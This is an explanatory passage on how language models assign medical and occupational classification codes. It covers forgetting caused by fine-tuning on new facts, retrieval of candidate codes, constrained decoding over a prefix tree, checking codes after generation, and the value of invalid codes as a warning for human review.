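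accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. Stopping early avoids most of this loss, but the model then doesn't learn the new facts, so this doesn't help someone who wants it to learn a catalogue.

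In the worst case, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model for 50 epochs only on facts it didn't know. It then correctly answered 56% of questions about facts it had previously known well. They call wrong answers like these "hallucinations", so the result is more about forgetting than about inventing things that don't exist.

Researchers have since confirmed the effect and found ways to reduce it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5's accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. They reduced the drop to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving far from its own earlier predictions, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other controlled studies that found the same harm in long answers and in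 ordinary instruction data.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They found that the harm was greatest when every training fact of one type, such as university degrees, was new to the model. Including a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. Training on an HPO catalogue could do similar harm, because almost all of its facts would be new to Llama 3.1 8B, which knew fewer than 1% of the identifiers before training.

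None of these four works tested codes as answers. Kaplan and colleagues came closest when they taught a model the locations of places with random names such as Loc_fcfb42. Learning even a million such facts caused almost no forgetting, while learning facts about places with realistic names caused a lot. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones when the names involved resemble each other. This result may not carry over to codes, because the random strings in their experiment were in the questions, whereas a question about a code contains an ordinary disease name and the random string is the answer.

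When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model forgot almost nothing but learned only 1% of the new facts. In the German experiment, Lenz and colleagues also trained only attention layers, yet their models gained more than 30 points on ICD-10. Perhaps these models already had latent knowledge of many of the codes. The German training data also repeated each code about 200 times per epoch, which may have been enough to teach new ones.

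The studies that used codes also found forgetting. Pericharla and colleagues' model got about 40 of the held-out GO identifiers right before fine-tuning, but afterwards it got about 30 of those wrong. It made no new errors on identifiers in the training set, few of which it had got right before. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found the same pattern in a sample of 43 GO terms that the model got right at the start, where it was more likely to forget terms left out of the training. The model trained on synthetic notes also did worse on general medical knowledge, with its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, falling from 79% to 71%.

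A developer who fine-tunes a model on an opaque code system should therefore include the codes the model already knows along with the new ones. No one has tested whether such training also makes a model invent more codes. Pericharla et al. and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi marked answers right or wrong but did not look up the wrong codes, so the model may now give the 30 forgotten GO terms either nonexistent numbers or the numbers of other terms.

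## Restricting the model to codes that exist

Training makes invalid codes rarer but cannot rule them out, because a trained model still writes each code one token at a time. Software with access to the catalogue can do more, by using it before, while or after the model answers.

| Method | What the software does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches for likely codes and puts them in the prompt | Nothing, since the model can still write some other code |
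| Constrained decoding | Blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed code | Every answer is in the list |
| Check afterwards | Looks up the finished code and rejects it if it is missing | No unlisted code gets through, but some texts end up without a code |

Like a classifier's fixed list, these methods don't guarantee that the code fits the text, and they will allow a retired code that is still in the list.

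### Searching for candidates

For retrieval, an embedding model first turns every catalogue entry into a vector. When a text arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software finds the entries whose vectors are closest. It then puts those entries and their codes in the language model's prompt, with an instruction to choose one.

The largest comparison of models at this task is *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026). It tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, the primary care classification. For "dor coluna" (back pain), the search results in the published prompt contain only three different codes: L02 for back pain, L03 for lower back pain and L86 for sciatica. The model had to copy one of them or leave the answer empty.

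Most models produced almost no invented codes. The preprint *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* attributes this to the search results, but the journal version presents that explanation only as a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test it. Testing it would require counting the invalid codes that the same models produce without search results.

The code system may also have helped. ICPC-2 has about 1,300 codes, each made of one of 17 letters followed by two digits. Only 1,700 strings fit that format, so a model that picked one at random would produce a real code about three quarters of the time.

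Retrieval improved accuracy, raising GPT-4o's F1 from 0.43 to between 0.70 and 0.81 (the preprint and the journal version give different figures). But most of the improvement came from the search engine. A program that always took the first search result would score 0.80, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored only 0.87. Five of the 33 models scored lower than the program.

### When the search misses the right code

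Born and colleagues also tested retrieval in their SNOMED CT study. The model picked out the phrases to code, the software found five candidate codes for each, and the model chose among them. The closest comparison is the mention setting, in which the model also found the phrases but wrote the codes from memory.

| Model | Nonexistent codes | Recall | Precision | Character overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
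| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% → 0% | 45.0% → 23.3% | 72.3% → 15.6% | 5.4% → 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% → 0.003% | 55.3% → 25.5% | 68.5% → 20.4% | 9.0% → 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% → 0.003% | 31.8% → 25.2% | 72.2% → 19.6% | 4.8% → 14.1% |

Each cell shows the result without retrieval, then with it. Even with retrieval, each Claude model invented one identifier, Opus for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and Sonnet for "foot drop", so including candidates in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will return an identifier that exists. About 0.6% of the distinct identifiers were retired codes, possibly because the search index contained some.

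With retrieval, recall and precision fell for all three models, but character overlap rose. Character overlap compares the stretches of text that the model and the test data assign to each concept, and it weights rare and common concepts equally. Retrieval may therefore have helped with rare concepts and hurt with common ones, though the study doesn't check this. Precision without retrieval was surprisingly high. Claude Opus 4.6 was right for only 45% of phrases when the prompt marked them, but its precision was 68% when it chose the phrases itself. Either it chose easier phrases or the two scores measure somewhat different things.

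The search was also basic. The index held only the official name of each SNOMED CT concept, and the software searched for the phrase without its context, which makes an abbreviation such as "MCV" hard to match. The ICPC-2 index, by contrast, had 73,563 expressions, more than 50 per code, including acronyms and everyday terms. Born and colleagues did not tune the search, so their results show only that poor retrieval can reduce accuracy.

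A study of occupational coding shows where a retrieval system loses the right code. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, coded 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in East Asia. They used ISCO-88, an international classification of occupations. Their system, OPERAG, works in three steps:

1. A search finds the 30 closest entries in the ISCO-88 index.
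2. The language model Qwen3-14B reads them and picks the best five, following rules modelled on those of expert coders.
3. The same model chooses one code from the five.

The system runs steps 2 and 3 five times and takes the most common answer. If the model returns several codes or breaks the required format, the system prompts it again.

| Stage | Job descriptions with the right code still available |
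|---|---|
| 30 search results | 87.8% |
| Best five | 69.4% |
| Final answer | 42.6% |

The search missed the right code in 12.2% of cases, and no later step could recover it. In many more cases, the model chose the wrong code from among real ones. The last step improved accuracy only slightly, since the code ranked first in step 2 was already right 41.4% of the time.

Three older coding tools scored 18% to 26% on the same data, and pairs of human coding centres agreed on 51% to 56%. Langezaal and colleagues don't report how many invalid codes the model produced, but the errors they give as examples are real codes. OPERAG coded 2.3% of bookkeepers correctly and classified more than half as accounting clerks. The two occupations involve similar tasks but differ in skill level, which a short job description rarely mentions.

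Some of these errors matter little because the researchers wanted the codes to estimate workers' exposure to hazards such as dust and solvents, and neighbouring occupations often have the same exposure. Exposure status (exposed or not) based on OPERAG's codes was correct for 90% to 99% of jobs, depending on the hazard. But for workers who were exposed, the figure fell to 73% for one group of solvents.

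### Putting the whole list in the prompt

If the list of allowed codes is short, the prompt can include all of it, so no search is needed. Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026), in *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, put 50 American codes for heart and breathing symptoms in the prompt. On 500 test notes, gpt-oss-120B reached an F1 of 0.87 and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.69.

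With that list, a model can follow instructions and still give an unusable code. To save space, the researchers left out codes with more than four characters. Shortness of breath is R06.02 in the full catalogue, but the closest entry in the prompt was R06.0, a heading that hospitals cannot bill. The researchers scored only the first three characters, so their results don't reflect this problem.

Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, tried a much longer list. They asked GPT-5 to assign codes from OPS, the German procedure catalogue, to 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. They repeated the test with different files attached. A report counted as correct only if all its codes were right.

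| Files attached | Reports coded correctly | Mistakes | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| OPS catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Coding rules for meningiomas | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| Sample phrases with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 |

The study divides hallucinations into "nonsense", codes that do not exist, and "misuse", real codes that do not match the operation. With the catalogue attached, the total number of hallucinations halved, and the rate of serious mistakes about the main procedure fell from 26% to 8%, but the number of fully correct reports did not change. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because the catalogue describes the codes without explaining how to apply them. The rules, which do explain this, raised accuracy by 35 points without the catalogue.

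The gain may be smaller elsewhere. All the reports came from one hospital and concerned one type of operation, and the hospital's own coding served as the standard. The published figures are also inconsistent. The first two rows each list 66 wrongly coded reports, but 44 correct ones would leave 56.

### Following a tree of listed codes

Constrained decoding enforces the list while the model writes. The software first arranges the codes in a prefix tree, in which codes with the same beginning share a branch. At each step it allows only the tokens that continue along a branch. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

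new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of the allowed tokens

A tree might contain five American lung cancer codes: C34.11 and C34.12 for the upper lobe (right and left), C34.2 for the middle lobe, and C34.31 and C34.32 for the lower lobe (right and left). In the earlier example of a middle-lobe tumour, the model's most likely answer was the nonexistent C34.21. The tree has no branch after C34.2, so the software ends the code there and returns the correct code, C34.2.

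The same tree can also turn an invented code into a real but wrong one. Suppose the tumour is in the lingula, which is part of the left upper lobe, so the correct code is C34.12. The lingula is the left lung's counterpart to the middle lobe, so a model might begin with C34.2 and add a 2 for the left side, producing C34.22, which doesn't exist. The probabilities below are made up, and each character is one token.

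| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| C34. | 2 (0.50), 1 (0.45), 3 (0.05) | Unchanged |
| C34.1 | 2 (0.90), 1 (0.10) | Unchanged |
| C34.2 | 2 (0.80), 1 (0.10), end of the code (0.10) | End of the code (1.00) |
| C34.3 | 2 (0.90), 1 (0.10) | Unchanged |

If the software always takes the most probable token, free generation gives C34.22, which does not exist. Constrained decoding gives C34.2, a real code for a lobe on the other side of the body.

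The next table shows what happens if the software draws tokens at random instead. The last column is for software that lets the model write freely, discards any unlisted code and draws again.

| Code | Free generation | Constrained decoding | Discard and draw again |
|---|---|---|---|
| C34.12 (correct) | 40.5% | 40.5% | 73.6% |
| C34.2 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| C34.11 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| C34.32 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
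| C34.31 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| C34.21 or C34.22 (not listed) | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |

Constrained decoding moves all the blocked probability to C34.2, because the model has already generated the start of that code when the block applies. Rejecting an invalid code and sampling again from the start spreads that probability over all five codes in proportion to their original probabilities.

### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

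Constrained decoding should not lower exact accuracy if the model writes only the code. If the software always takes the most probable token, any listed code the model would have written freely stays the same, because the tree allows every token in it, and only answers that were already wrong can change. If the software draws tokens at random, the correct code's probability stays the same or rises, because rescaling never lowers the probability of an allowed token.

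This argument fails if the constraint changes more than the code. OPERAG's model reasons before it gives a code, which a model that must start with a code cannot do. The software can avoid this problem by applying the tree only to the final answer. Tokens may also cause a problem, because a model may write the end of C34.11 as one token, "11", or as two, "1" and "1". A tree that contains only one of these versions may force the model away from the one it would normally use.

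Constrained decoding also does worse than some other ways of enforcing the list. In the lingula example, it gives the right code 40.5% of the time, while drawing again gives it 74% of the time. Software could also compute the original probability of every complete code and choose the highest, which here is C34.12. That is easy with five codes but slow with 78,000. Beam search approximates this with less computation by keeping several unfinished codes at each step and comparing their original probabilities. In this example, a beam of two is enough to find C34.12.

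The size of these effects in real coding is unclear. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used constrained decoding for both the ordinary codes and the new identifiers, so they had no unconstrained version to compare. The most useful test would be to run one model on the same texts with free generation, with token-by-token blocking and with beam search, and count how many invented codes become correct and how many become valid but wrong.

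### Checking the finished code

Checking codes after the model generates them works with any model, including commercial ones that don't let users alter token probabilities. Yu's Hybrid-Code v2 uses the language model BioMistral-7B to suggest codes for a patient record, then looks them up in a codebook and tests for evidence, negation and timing. These checks together take less than 0.1 seconds of the roughly 1.5 seconds per record.

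The output no longer contained nonexistent codes, but about 12% of its codes existed but were incorrect. The 12% is based on the 88% precision in the results table, though the abstract gives 92%.

Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile. When Yu switched off only the test for negated diagnoses, 8% of the output codes were nonexistent, although the codebook lookup should still have rejected them. For GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, Yu reports that 18% of the codes did not exist and 90% were correct. These figures add up to more than 100%, so both can be true only if some of the reference codes were missing from the codebook. The case for checking codes afterwards therefore depends less on these measurements than on the fact that a lookup, by design, rejects any code not in the codebook.

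A program that checks codes also needs a rule for handling the ones it rejects. If it just drops them, those diagnoses disappear from the record. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 will usually produce the same code, so a retry needs a higher temperature or a different prompt. The program can also pass the text to a person.

### Invalid codes as a warning

An invalid code is a visible sign that the model did not know the answer. Forcing the model to give a listed code removes that sign.

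Suppose a registry codes 1,000 diagnoses, and the model gets 700 right, gives valid but wrong codes for 200 and invalid codes for 100. A lookup catches the 100 invalid codes and a person corrects them, which leaves 200 errors in the database. Now suppose constrained decoding turns 30 of the 100 invalid codes into right ones and 70 into valid but wrong ones. The model's accuracy rises from 70% to 73% and no one has to correct the 100 codes by hand, but the database now has 270 errors because the lookup can't detect the additional 70.

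The meningioma study suggests that an invalid code can be a warning about the whole answer. Its averages imply that GPT-5 gave about 94 nonexistent codes across the five versions of the test, all in about 31 of the 500 answers, or roughly three per affected answer. The 78 misused codes were spread over about 65 answers. A hospital that finds a nonexistent code should therefore probably review the whole answer instead of just deleting that code. The study doesn't report how often the real codes in those answers were wrong, so it's unclear how reliable the warning is.

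One way to keep a warning is to let the model answer "no code". The ICPC-2 prompt allowed this, but the models seldom did it and sometimes chose a code even for an unintelligible phrase. De Almeida and colleagues sorted the wrong choices by cause:

- In 49%, a right code was among the search results but the model chose another.
- In 35%, the phrase was too vague for any code.
- In 16%, a right code existed but the search had not found it.

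In about half of these errors, the model should have left the answer empty. All the chosen codes could still have passed a lookup.

When the search has found a right code, the benchmark penalizes an empty answer as much as a wrong one, so a model gains little by declining. GPT-4o left more answers empty than most models, while Llama 4 Scout almost always gave a code. With ten search results, GPT-4o had higher precision than Llama 4 Scout (82% against 73%) but a lower F1 (0.77 against 0.83). A registry that worries most about hidden errors might still prefer GPT-4o.

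In constrained decoding, "no code" can be a branch of the tree, but the software would have to offer it at every step. Offering it only at the start would not help in the lingula example, where the trouble begins after C34.2.

Another option is to use a confidence score to decide which codes need review. Some older occupational coding tools accept a code automatically when its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold such as 95%, and send the rest to a person. Langezaal and colleagues warn that language models' confidence is poorly calibrated, whether it comes from token probabilities or from asking the model. They suggest having experts code a sample first, then using it to adjust the scores to match how often the model is right. OPERAG gives no confidence score, but its five votes might provide a rough one, since a 3–2 split suggests more doubt than a unanimous vote.

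The amount of probability that constrained decoding blocks could help identify codes that need review. In the lingula example, the software blocks 90% of the probability after C34.2, which would be a good reason to have a person check the code. This signal would miss errors where the model is confident in a code that is listed but wrong.

A registry can also use the constraint and still keep the original warning. It would first let the model answer without the constraint, then check whether the code exists. If it doesn't, the registry would send the case to a person, with the constrained answer attached only as a suggestion.
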